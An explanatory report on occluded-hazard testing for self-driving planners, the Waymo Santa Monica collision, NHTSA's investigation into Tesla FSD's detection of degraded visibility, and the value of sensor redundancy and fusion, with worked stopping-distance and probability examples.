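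OnCue starts with a reference car that follows the recorded route and responds to the recorded traffic but not to the added road user. The researchers choose a contact point and a reaction window W, the time between the road user becoming visible and contact with the reference car. OnCue calculates when the reference car will reach the contact point, subtracts W, and finds the first place on the road user's route that the car could see at that moment. It adds a hidden starting position, and a trained motion model generates 64 candidate paths that aim to reach the first visible place and the contact point at the set times. OnCue then discards paths that reveal the road user too early or miss the requested window by more than 0.2 s. Among the valid paths, 90.1% to 96.6%, depending on the type of road user, hit both times to within 0.2 s.

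A second program then searches up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres for one that would have avoided the crash. If it finds a safe manoeuvre that starts when the hazard appears, the test is "Reactive". If it finds one only when the car can see the hazard earlier, as though the obstacle were transparent, the test is "Anticipatory". In an Anticipatory test, braking or steering after the pedestrian becomes visible is too late to avoid the crash, so the car has to approach differently.

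Ma and colleagues ran five planners through the same situations twice. In masked runs, the planner received no information about hidden road users. In unmasked runs, it received that information as if the obstacles were transparent, though they were still solid. The table gives the collision rates for 61 Anticipatory pedestrian tests. The last column gives an average speed, calculated from the median distance covered in four seconds with the pedestrian removed.

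| Planner | Masked | Unmasked | Speed with no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based driver | 100% | 7.2% | 37 km/h |
| The same driver, set to go slower | 11.6% | 3.1% | 22 km/h |
| The same driver, with imagined hidden hazards | 23.7% | 7.2% | 15 km/h |
| PDM-Closed, which scores several proposed paths | 83.8% | 53.5% | 37 km/h |
| LatentDriver, a learned planner | 73.9% | 73.9% | 41 km/h |

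The simple driver's 100% collision rate was almost guaranteed by the choice of tests, since it behaves much like the reference car and these are the cases where the reference car could not avoid a collision after the hazard appeared. Its rate fell to 7.2% when it could see pedestrians through the obstacle, so seeing them earlier prevented most of its collisions. PDM-Closed still hit more than half of the pedestrians when it could see them through the obstacle, so hiding explains only part of its failures. LatentDriver did no better than when the pedestrians were hidden. Ma and colleagues think this is because it only takes in objects within an 80 by 20 m area, which can leave out a pedestrian who is in plain view.

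Slowing down made the largest difference among the masked runs, and the planner that allowed for hidden hazards was both slower and less safe than the one that simply drove slowly. Both results are weaker than they look, because in some runs without a collision the car never triggered the pedestrian's movement or arrived too late for the planned encounter. The study's strict definition of success excludes these runs, and by that definition the slower driver completed only 6.1% of the pedestrian tests successfully.

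The researchers also varied the warning time W between one, two and three seconds while keeping the scene and the contact point fixed. PDM-Closed hit the cyclist in 59.1% of situations with one second of warning and in 5.5% with three. This is expected from the stopping condition, because a car travelling at nearly 40 km/h is above the limit for a one-second warning and far below it for two. LatentDriver collided more often with longer warnings. In 29 cyclist situations it avoided a collision with one second of warning but crashed with three. It was typically about a second ahead of the reference car, so with the shorter warning it had often passed before the cyclist arrived. With three seconds of warning, its median peak braking in those 29 situations was zero. If the test had used only a one-second warning, LatentDriver would have appeared to avoid a cyclist it never responded to.

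Another method of finding occlusion failures keeps only collisions that disappear when the obstacle is made transparent. When Ma and colleagues applied this rule to 515 OnCue candidates, it kept 56, but in 35 of those the car could still have avoided the crash after the hazard appeared. In 378 of 484 Reactive tests, the car could avoid the crash even if it began its manoeuvre half a second late. However, the search program used everyone's future movements, so some of these manoeuvres would be much harder for a real planner to choose.

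OnCue's safe manoeuvres can also serve as training examples. LatentDriver collided in 78.4% of Reactive tests after further training on ordinary logs, and in 23.7% when that training included OnCue's examples. With the hazards removed, the model trained with OnCue's examples covered an average of 58 m in eight seconds instead of 71 m, and hit other road users in 4.6% of tests instead of 0.4%. All these encounters are less realistic because recorded vehicles cannot make way for a road user who was not in the original scene. The added road user touched a recorded vehicle in 124 of the 644 tests, but leaving those tests out did not change the main trends for pedestrians and cyclists.

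### Paired scenes with and without a pedestrian

OnCue tests planning with perfect detection of anything in the line of sight, but a car that drives from camera images also has to recognise the pedestrian. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output a path to drive, and LAW, a camera-based planner without the language component. The researchers rebuilt recorded streets in 3D and inserted a vehicle with an adult or child hidden behind it. Their final test set has 200 of these scenes, with 1.1 to 2 seconds of warning. Each is paired with a scene that has the same obstructing vehicle but no pedestrian.

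The empty scenes serve as matched controls. Before any extra training, 96.7% of LAW's planned paths avoided a collision, the best initial result of the three models, but it also braked unnecessarily in every empty scene and made hardly any progress. When the researchers trained ReCogDrive, one of the two language-based models, without the empty scenes, its collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%. But its progress on empty roads fell by two-thirds, because it had learned to brake near parked vehicles whether or not anyone was there.

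Luo and colleagues then let the models control the simulated car in 163 pairs. "Final" in the table means after all training, including two rounds in which the model controlled the car.

| Model | Version | Hit the pedestrian | Got past safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | Original | 43.6% | 15.3% |
| ReCogDrive | Final | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| AutoVLA | Original | 35.6% | 59.5% |
| AutoVLA | Final | 12.3% | 78.5% |
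| LAW | Original | 0% | 0% |
| LAW | Final | 1.8% | 42.3% |

AutoVLA's driving got worse after the first stage of training before improving later. After that stage, it planned more collision-free paths from fixed points along a recorded approach, but when its decisions moved the car, it hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs. Small choices early in the approach change the car's speed and position when it reaches the pedestrian. A test that repeatedly puts the car back on a safe path hides this effect.

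In the fixed-point tests, both language-based models improved mainly by slowing before they reached the parked vehicle. Over five rounds of training, ReCogDrive's score for slowing early rose from 0.30 to 0.63, while its score for braking harder once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.05 to 0.19. The lower approach speed prevented many collisions, but the models still responded poorly to a pedestrian in front of them.

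The researchers also tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track with a pedestrian dummy. The original version passed the dummy safely in one of five runs, and the version from the first stage of training did so in four of five. The first-stage version was typically moving at 10 km/h when the dummy appeared, compared with 14 km/h for the original, and had 3.6 s before reaching the dummy's path instead of 1.9 s. Even the original had about 7.6 m to stop and needed only 3 m with prompt, hard braking, so it failed because it did not respond. The final version, which had done best in simulation, succeeded in two of five runs. With so few runs, chance could easily account for these differences.

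### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation five days later. Its opening notice describes a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV towards the school, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later drew on video from the school and the robotaxi for its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to this account, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the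 opposite lane, and the girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Suburban would have stood between her and the approaching robotaxi, but it was waiting in traffic, whereas NHTSA's notice describes a double-parked SUV. A planner that treated only parked vehicles as hiding places would not have allowed for a child behind the Suburban.

McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* quotes a statement in which Waymo said its system detected the girl "as soon as they began to emerge" and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph and the braking but gives no impact speed. It places the impact near the car's front-right headlight, and the girl was crossing from the car's left, so she had almost cleared its path.

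Waymo also claimed that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). The stopping formula gives a rough check. If the car and the driver both brake at 8 m/s², hitting her at 6 mph rather than 14 mph takes about 2 m more braking. At 17 mph, a car covers 2 m in roughly a quarter of a second. The claim therefore holds if an attentive driver would start braking about a quarter of a second later than the robotaxi, which is plausible.

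In the comparison, however, the human driver appears to approach at the same speed as the robotaxi. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes the company's framework for modelling how quickly drivers respond once a crash is imminent, by which time they have already chosen a speed. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, told Axios that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route.

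Waymo's own figures give this criticism some support. Each metre of braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, so the braking that slowed the robotaxi from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped a car doing √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. This is true for any reaction delay and braking force, as long as both stay the same and the girl appears at the same distance. At 15 mph the robotaxi would have stopped before reaching her. With the half-second delay and 8 m/s² used earlier, even a human driver who reacted a quarter of a second later would have stopped in time from about 13 mph. Waymo's faster reactions therefore helped about as much as driving 3 or 4 mph slower would have.

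In Waymo's defence, the speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph. At that speed, a car with the same reactions would have hit the girl at around 23 mph, and many human drivers are less attentive than the one in Waymo's model. But a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the impact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the robotaxi was probably exceeding that limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the NTSB has not given the robotaxi's speed in the zone. A car leaving the zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph within about 5 m under ordinary acceleration, before it needed to brake.

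NHTSA is investigating whether the robotaxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining whether Waymo's vehicles keep to speed limits in school zones and how the robotaxi behaved after the impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB found that the robotaxi stopped almost immediately and that a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services. It had not determined a probable cause when it published its account on 3 March 2026, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since.

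## Detecting that the sensors can no longer see: the Tesla investigation

Planning software can calculate which part of the road a parked van hides and slow the car accordingly. Fog and glare have no outline, so the software has to estimate from the images how much of the road is hidden. Degradation detection means detecting that a driving system's own sensing has become unreliable. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's driver assistance does this well enough.

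### How a car can tell that it has lost visibility

To detect that it can no longer see, a camera-based system can start by checking the quality of its images. Fog lowers contrast and blurs edges, while glare drives a patch of pixels to their maximum value, and software can measure both in every frame. But a snow-covered field also gives a pale image with few edges, and an unlit country road gives a dark one, so a system that relied on image quality alone would raise many false alarms.

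A car can also check how confident its detection software is. If the scores for vehicles and lane markings fall together, the cameras have probably lost visibility. But confidence can stay high when it shouldn't. The lidar detector Lee tested in heavy fog gave its usual scores while missing a stationary car. An empty road is also a problem, because there are no objects for the software to score.

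Changes over time can also suggest that the sensors are losing visibility. If a lorry that the software has followed for ten seconds vanishes without leaving the lane, the sensors may no longer be able to see it. If the software normally traces lane markings for 80 m and now loses them at 30 m, it can also roughly estimate how far the sensors can see, which the planner needs to choose a speed.

A classifier, usually a trained neural network, combines these clues into a single score, and the system reacts when the score passes a threshold. Engineers may also require the score to stay high for a moment, so that low sun flickering between trees doesn't set off an alarm, but a car at 110 km/h travels about 15 m during a half-second wait.

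To train the classifier, people have to label example images as clear or degraded. The right label depends on the car's speed, because fog that is harmless in town can be dangerous on a motorway. A car that can detect a stopped vehicle 40 m ahead can safely travel at up to 78 km/h, according to the stopping formula used earlier with a half-second delay and hard braking on a dry road. At 110 km/h, it would need to detect the vehicle from 74 m away.

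Once the system has recognised the problem, it can slow the car, warn the driver, hand over control or stop. A warning is the slowest remedy because the driver has to notice it, look up and work out what is wrong. If that takes 2.5 seconds, a warning at 110 km/h has to come at least 4.4 seconds, or 135 m, before the obstacle to leave room to brake. If fog prevents the cameras from detecting a stopped car until it is 60 m away, a warning triggered by that car comes too late, so the fog itself has to trigger the warning. Slowing to 70 km/h first would cut the distance the driver needs to 72 m, so a system that slows the car while it warns gives the driver a much better chance of stopping in time.

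### Setting the alarm threshold

No threshold catches every loss of visibility without false alarms, because some clear scenes get worse scores than some degraded ones. The table illustrates this trade-off with invented figures. A detector runs on 10,000 ten-second stretches of driving (about 28 hours), and the cameras are badly degraded in 100 of them.

| Threshold (invented example) | Degraded, alarm | Degraded, no alarm | Clear, false alarm | Clear, no alarm |
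|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 198 | 9,702 |
| Score above 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 9,890 |

Engineers call a table like this a confusion matrix, and its columns are true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. With the lower threshold, the detector misses 10 degraded stretches but raises about seven false alarms an hour. If the car braked each time, its owner would probably switch the system off, and a driver following behind might hit the car. With the higher threshold, the detector raises a false alarm only about once every three hours, but it misses 40% of the degraded stretches.

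An overall accuracy figure would not show this. The detector is right 97.9% of the time with the lower threshold and 99.5% with the higher one, so a company could truthfully report better accuracy after an update that made its cars miss four times as much fog. Even a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time, because visibility is usually fine.

The best threshold depends on what the alarm does. Let p be the probability that sensing is degraded, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when

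p · M > (1 − p) · F, or p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary gentle slowdown, the car should ease off once p passes 2%. If unnecessary hard braking is ten times as bad as the slowdown, the threshold for hard braking is 17%. A car can therefore respond in stages, easing off on weak evidence and braking hard only on stronger evidence. This works only if the scores match how often stretches are actually degraded, so that about one in ten of the stretches scored at 0.1 is degraded. The raw scores of neural networks often don't match until engineers adjust them.

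A confusion matrix also doesn't show when an alarm came. An alarm in the last second of a ten-second stretch counts as a true positive even if the car has almost reached the obstacle. The matrix also doesn't show whether 40 misses came from 40 separate places or from one long fog bank, which would be very different failures of the detector.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the notice that opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, describes four crashes in which a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

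The pedestrian died on 28 November 2023 on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix, Arizona. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report, the 71-year-old woman had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier crash, in sun glare that impaired visibility. A Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed. Her family later settled a lawsuit against Tesla on undisclosed terms.

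On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed this first stage, preliminary evaluation PE24031, and opened engineering analysis EA26002. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The upgrade means NHTSA saw enough to keep investigating, but it is not a ruling that the cars are defective.

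| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes counted | 4 | 9 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Suspected problem | Engineering controls fail to react appropriately to reduced visibility | Degradation detection fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The alleged defect became narrower as the investigation grew. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency's first set of questions to Tesla, described it as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately" to reduced visibility. That description would clearly have covered a car that recognised fog but kept its speed, while the 2026 wording might not if the car had also warned its driver in good time.

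### What NHTSA found

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice that opened the engineering analysis, contains the main findings so far. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, failed to alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. The notice doesn't give the timing of the alerts in seconds or specify whether the classifier recognised the problem late or the car was slow to tell the driver.

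NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar conditions. In these too, FSD either did not detect that its cameras' view was degraded or did not alert the driver in time to react. In each one, NHTSA says, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A common-cause failure, in which one condition disables several supposedly separate safeguards, would explain this pattern, because FSD uses the same cameras to find the vehicle ahead and to notice that visibility is poor. Sun glare may also dazzle the driver, who is supposed to be the final safeguard.

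These crashes can't show how often degradation detection fails. NHTSA selected only drives that ended in a crash, and if FSD recognised the fog on another drive and the driver took over safely, there would be no crash to report. The findings give examples of only one outcome in the confusion matrix, "degraded, no alarm", and no information about the other three.

The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that it describes as potentially related.

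Tesla introduced its degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It started developing an update to it on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the Arizona death to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it.

That is a weak result for the update, even on Tesla's account. Affecting a crash could mean warning the driver a little earlier without preventing the impact, and Tesla apparently claims no effect in the other six. The result may also overstate the update's benefit. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, refers to updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes. If engineers used some of the nine crashes to design this update, it would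 probably do better on those crashes than on new ones. But nine crashes are too few to predict what the update would do across millions of cars. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a new information request with 24 questions. The questions show what an investigator needs to judge degradation detection, though they are not evidence that the answers are bad. Most of the information requested would be useful for any self-driving system.

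NHTSA asks for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions, in fog, in smoke and in glare. It also asks how accurately FSD measures relative speed. Detecting means registering that something is there, and classifying means recognising what it is. The difference matters if the planner brakes only for objects it can classify. If a car detects an object at 80 m but classifies it at 40 m, its safe speed might be 115 km/h based on the detection distance but 78 km/h based on the classification distance.

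Tesla must also give the fog density or visibility range for each detection distance, where it has one, because a distance "in fog" means very little without it. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must provide comparable test data. If it has no comparable data either, it must explain how it expects performance to fall and why.

NHTSA also asks separately how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity, to alert the driver and to decide whether to stay engaged, and how long it waits between an alert and handing over control. If FSD took two seconds to recognise fog and half a second to issue the alert, the car would cover 76 m at 110 km/h before the driver could begin to react. Adding the 135 m that the driver needs in the earlier example gives a total of 211 m from the point where the fog comes into view.

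NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot detect at all. Because a detector leaves no record of fog it misses, Tesla can answer this well only if it has compared FSD's output with something independent, such as a visibility meter or images that people have labelled.

NHTSA wants the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for two pieces of Tesla software, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also asks for their thresholds, the dates and reasons for any changes, and the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or airborne dust. That last number can matter more than the size of the dataset, because millions of training images may include very few dust storms. Tesla must also supply ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe, which would let investigators check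 whether the labels make sense.

NHTSA also asks about every public update since 1 April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. For each one, it asks how the rates of correct alarms and misses changed. In effect, it is asking whether Tesla raised a detection threshold to make the ride smoother and accepted that the system would miss more fog. The letter contains no evidence that Tesla did so. An update can also reduce both false alarms and misses, for example through better training data, and the counts before and after would show which had happened.

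In its internal documents, Tesla often measures performance in "regressions", and NHTSA asks the company to define the term. In software engineering, a regression is usually something that worked in an older version and fails in a newer one. A count of regressions by that definition would leave out any fog that every version had failed to detect.

NHTSA treats it as established that in 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency asks why, and what studies Tesla did on whether drivers would still notice the alert and respond. Electrek accurately describes the change as softening a warning, though a softer warning is not always less safe. If false alarms were common, drivers may have learned to ignore the red alert. A quieter alert distracts drivers less when it is wrong, so Tesla could also have lowered the threshold and shown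 it earlier. But without a chime, a driver who is looking out of the side window won't notice a message on the screen. Nobody outside Tesla can say which effect was larger without the alarm counts and a study of how drivers responded.

NHTSA asks whether drivers can swipe an alert away, and at what confidence value each alert appears. It also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each one matches what the system can do. Tesla posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video stating that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over when fog thickens, and may treat an alert as a minor fault.

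For each crash, NHTSA requests the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, the car's speed at impact, and the updates installed at the time. These records could show how many seconds "immediately before" was in each case. But they would cover only crashes in which FSD was engaged at some point in the last 15 seconds, while the 2024 request used 30 seconds. If FSD handed over control 20 seconds before a crash, the newer definition would exclude that crash.

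NHTSA asked Tesla for the total miles driven each month with FSD and its other driving modes, but not for the miles driven in poor visibility, so the data would not give the agency a crash rate for fog. Whether nine crashes is a lot depends on how far the cars drove in fog, dust and glare. To measure that distance, Tesla would need a reliable visibility detector or weather records matched to each drive.

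### Tesla's defence

Tesla's main defence is that the driver is responsible. The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026) notes that FSD works only as driver assistance and requires drivers to remain in control at all times. This defence has some merit, because an attentive driver can see thick fog through the windscreen without needing an alert.

But the driver can't see what the cameras see. Low sun may dazzle a camera behind the windscreen while the driver, with a visor down, still has a fair view of the road. The car may hold its lane perfectly until it fails to brake. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for selecting the operational design domain, that is, for judging whether conditions were suitable for FSD. To do that, a driver needs to know the system's limits and when the car has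 reached them. Drivers who are told to supervise therefore still need a good visibility warning.

The defence also does not apply to a car without a driver, so even a perfect record of timely alerts from supervised cars would not show that a driverless robotaxi was safe. Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025) reported that NHTSA had asked Tesla how its planned robotaxis in Austin would react to reduced visibility.

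Tesla also says that it has improved its cameras' performance, and IT之家 reports that it has updated their hardware and software. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced what it called "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla said this eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests software that works from the camera's raw light readings instead of a picture processed for viewing. Raw readings usually cover a wider range of brightness, so they could preserve the outline of a pedestrian near the sun when ordinary processing would turn the whole area white.

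This would not help where light has already saturated the pixels, and it would do little about fog or dust. Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, concerns only glare. NHTSA has asked for test results and for an assessment of whether photon-counting would have improved detection in each crash. It has also asked whether Tesla changed the failsafe thresholds when it introduced the feature. A classifier's scores can change with its input, so a threshold chosen for the old images may be too high or too low for the new ones.

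Much of Tesla's evidence is confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply secret permanently. Those parts include explanations of how FSD performs in reduced visibility and Tesla's analysis of how effective it is. Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to improve their vehicles and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had requested confidentiality for the whole of a later reply, so no public version existed. This secrecy may be commercially reasonable, but because of it outsiders have to rely on NHTSA's summaries and can't check the claim about three of the nine crashes.

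Tesla's answers to the 24 questions of July 2026 were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, after Tesla said it needed more time to compile the material. The eight include the questions on individual crashes, photon-counting, driver alerts and needless braking, and a request for the background to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The original deadline still applied to the questions on detection distances, recognition times, failsafe counts and the reasons for the change from red to yellow.

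### The death on Interstate 80

At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The 26-year-old driver told police that FSD was engaged. The California Highway Patrol said dashcam video showed the car travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h), then braking and steering left before its right front struck the man (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). At least one other vehicle then hit him.

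The published accounts mention no fog, smoke or glare. It was dark, but NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility may not cover ordinary darkness. On the evidence so far, the crash doesn't belong with the nine in the investigation.

Darkness may still have shortened the distance at which the cameras could detect him. At 70 mph, with the half-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 77 m to stop. The man was walking from the right shoulder towards the central divider, and the car hit him in the second lane. California numbers its lanes from the divider, so if the road had three or more lanes at that point, he had already crossed at least one of them. Crossing one lane takes about two and a half seconds at a normal walking pace, and the Tesla would have covered roughly 80 m in that time. The system might just have been able to stop if it had detected him as he stepped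 off the shoulder, but it would have had to do so from the full 80 m away on a dark motorway.

The video doesn't show whether FSD, a separate emergency-braking function or the driver applied the brakes. IT之家's *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (2026) pointed out on 5 November that the evidence that FSD was engaged came mainly from the driver, and that the Highway Patrol had neither published the car's data nor decided who was at fault. The car's logs could show whether FSD was engaged, when it first detected the man, and whether it registered any loss of visibility.

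## What a second type of sensor adds, and what it leaves uncovered

Tesla's FSD uses the same cameras to detect a stopped car and to notice fog, so thick fog can prevent both. Sensor redundancy means using several sensors so that one can still detect a hazard when another fails. A second sensor could help, but only if it still works in fog.

### How often two sensors miss the same hazard

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000 hazards. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that disables both. If p is the miss rate and β is the share of misses with a common cause, the joint miss rate is

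βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss the same hazard 0.01% of the time. If 10% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, the pair misses 0.1% of hazards through shared causes and about 0.008% through independent misses. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the rate for an independent pair. Even if only 1% of the misses share a cause, the joint rate is double that of an independent pair.

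Adding a third sensor that fails for the same reason as the others would leave the share of hazards that all the sensors miss at about 0.10%. A much worse sensor that misses 20% of hazards, but for unrelated reasons, would cut that share to about 0.02%. An extra sensor that fails often can therefore be more useful than one that fails rarely, if it fails at different times from the existing sensors.

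Smoke is a common cause of failure for cameras and lidar, since both depend on light. Radar waves are thousands of times longer than light waves and pass through smoke almost unaffected. The invented figures below show how much this matters when 1% of hazards occur in smoke and all three sensors have the same average miss rate.

| Sensor (invented example) | Misses in clear air | Misses in smoke | Average |
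|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| Lidar | 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| Radar | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The camera and lidar together miss 0.81% of hazards, hardly better than either one alone, because in smoke the pair still misses 81%. The camera and radar together miss about 0.01%. A real radar would do worse with a child standing beside a parked car. But even if the radar missed 20% of hazards in all conditions, it and the camera would miss only about 0.2% together.

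Field tests support this pairing. *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026) recorded a route with lidar on a clear day, then retraced it by radar after a 20 by 20 m area had been filled with dense chemical smoke. The smoke badly degraded the lidar data but did not affect the radar. In *AF-RLIO*'s smoke test, the positioning method without radar had an error of 12.8 m, while three methods with radar had errors of 0.55 to 0.67 m. These tests measured positioning, which relies on large fixed surroundings, so they don't show that radar would have detected a child.

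Two sensors can also fail together because of a fault inside the car, since they may share a power supply or a computer. Their detectors may also have been trained on the same recordings. If those recordings include few children crouching beside cars, both detectors may miss such a child even in clear air.

### Combining sensors that disagree

A car with two sensors needs a rule for what to do when only one reports a hazard. The table compares four simple rules over a million short stretches of road, 1,000 of which contain a hazard. Each sensor misses 1% of the hazards and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the empty stretches, and all errors are independent.

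| The car brakes when (invented example) | Hazards missed | Unnecessary braking |
|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor reports a hazard | 10 | About 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors reports a hazard | 0.1 | About 2,000 |
| Both of two sensors report a hazard | 20 | 1 |
| At least two of three sensors report a hazard | 0.3 | 3 |

Braking when either sensor reports an obstacle misses the fewest hazards but doubles the unnecessary braking. Braking only when both report one almost eliminates unnecessary braking but misses twice as many hazards as a single sensor. The two-out-of-three vote can fail completely in smoke, although it looks like the best compromise. If the three sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar, the camera and lidar report nothing, so the car doesn't brake even if the radar detects an obstacle.

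The vote fails because it counts a camera's failure to detect anyone as evidence of a clear road, even when the camera could not have detected anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives a better answer. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone is ahead, and that the radar reports a person but the camera doesn't. The radar's report multiplies the odds by 990, because it is 990 times as likely when someone is there (99%) as when nobody is (0.1%). In clear air, the camera's non-detection divides the odds by about 100, so the chance that someone is there is about 1%. In smoke that makes the camera miss 90% of people, the non-detection hardly changes the odds, so the chance is about 47%.

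With the invented numbers used earlier, the car should ease off when the chance of an obstacle is above 2% and brake hard when it is above 17%. So the same radar echo should make it brake hard in smoke and do nothing in clear air. If the car fails to detect that its camera has lost visibility, it will discount a correct radar report, so much of the benefit of a second sensor depends on detecting when the first is degraded.

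Research on positioning has reached a similar conclusion. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) argues that reliable positioning in smoky tunnels needs both complementary sensors and a way to tell when lidar has become unreliable. The system in *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026) uses its camera images to estimate how much light is getting through the smoke. When the estimate falls far enough, the system gives the images less weight and starts using speed measurements from radar.

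Engineers can combine data from the sensors before or after detection. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the resulting lists of objects. Engineers can easily see which sensor detected what, and a failed sensor removes only its own list. But late fusion can discard weak evidence. If the camera and the radar each detect a child with a confidence of 0.4, and both detectors drop anything below 0.5, the child appears on neither list.

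Early fusion combines the measurements before anything is detected. Many recent systems take an intermediate approach, in which a separate neural network (an encoder) for each sensor turns its data into features on a shared overhead map of the scene, and another network detects objects on the combined map. Faint traces of a child from two sensors can then add up to a detection. The drawback is that the network learns in training how far to rely on each sensor. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) warns that closely coupled systems assume every sensor is always available, which makes them vulnerable when one fails.

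### What detectors lose when a sensor fails

Researchers can measure this vulnerability by switching off one sensor and running the detector again. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on BEVFusion, a well-established detector that combines cameras and lidar. The results are given as mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it makes false detections. BEVFusion scored 66.9 out of 100 with both sensors, 56.4 without the camera and 1.1 without lidar.

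The camera images contain far more information than a score of 1.1 suggests. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, report a score of 35.6 for a camera-only version of BEVFusion on the same driving dataset. The combined network in the first study had apparently learned to depend on lidar so heavily that it could hardly use the camera images without it.

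Training can reduce this dependence. Essl and colleagues retrained the later stages of the network on a mixture of complete data, lidar alone and cameras alone. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector trained with random sensor dropouts. The table shows how much of its full mAP each system kept. It also includes UniBEV, an existing design that Essl and colleagues used for comparison.

| System | Score kept without cameras | Score kept without lidar |
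|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 84% | 2% |
| SB-BEVFusion, the retrained version | 96% | 30% |
| UniBEV | 91% | 55% |
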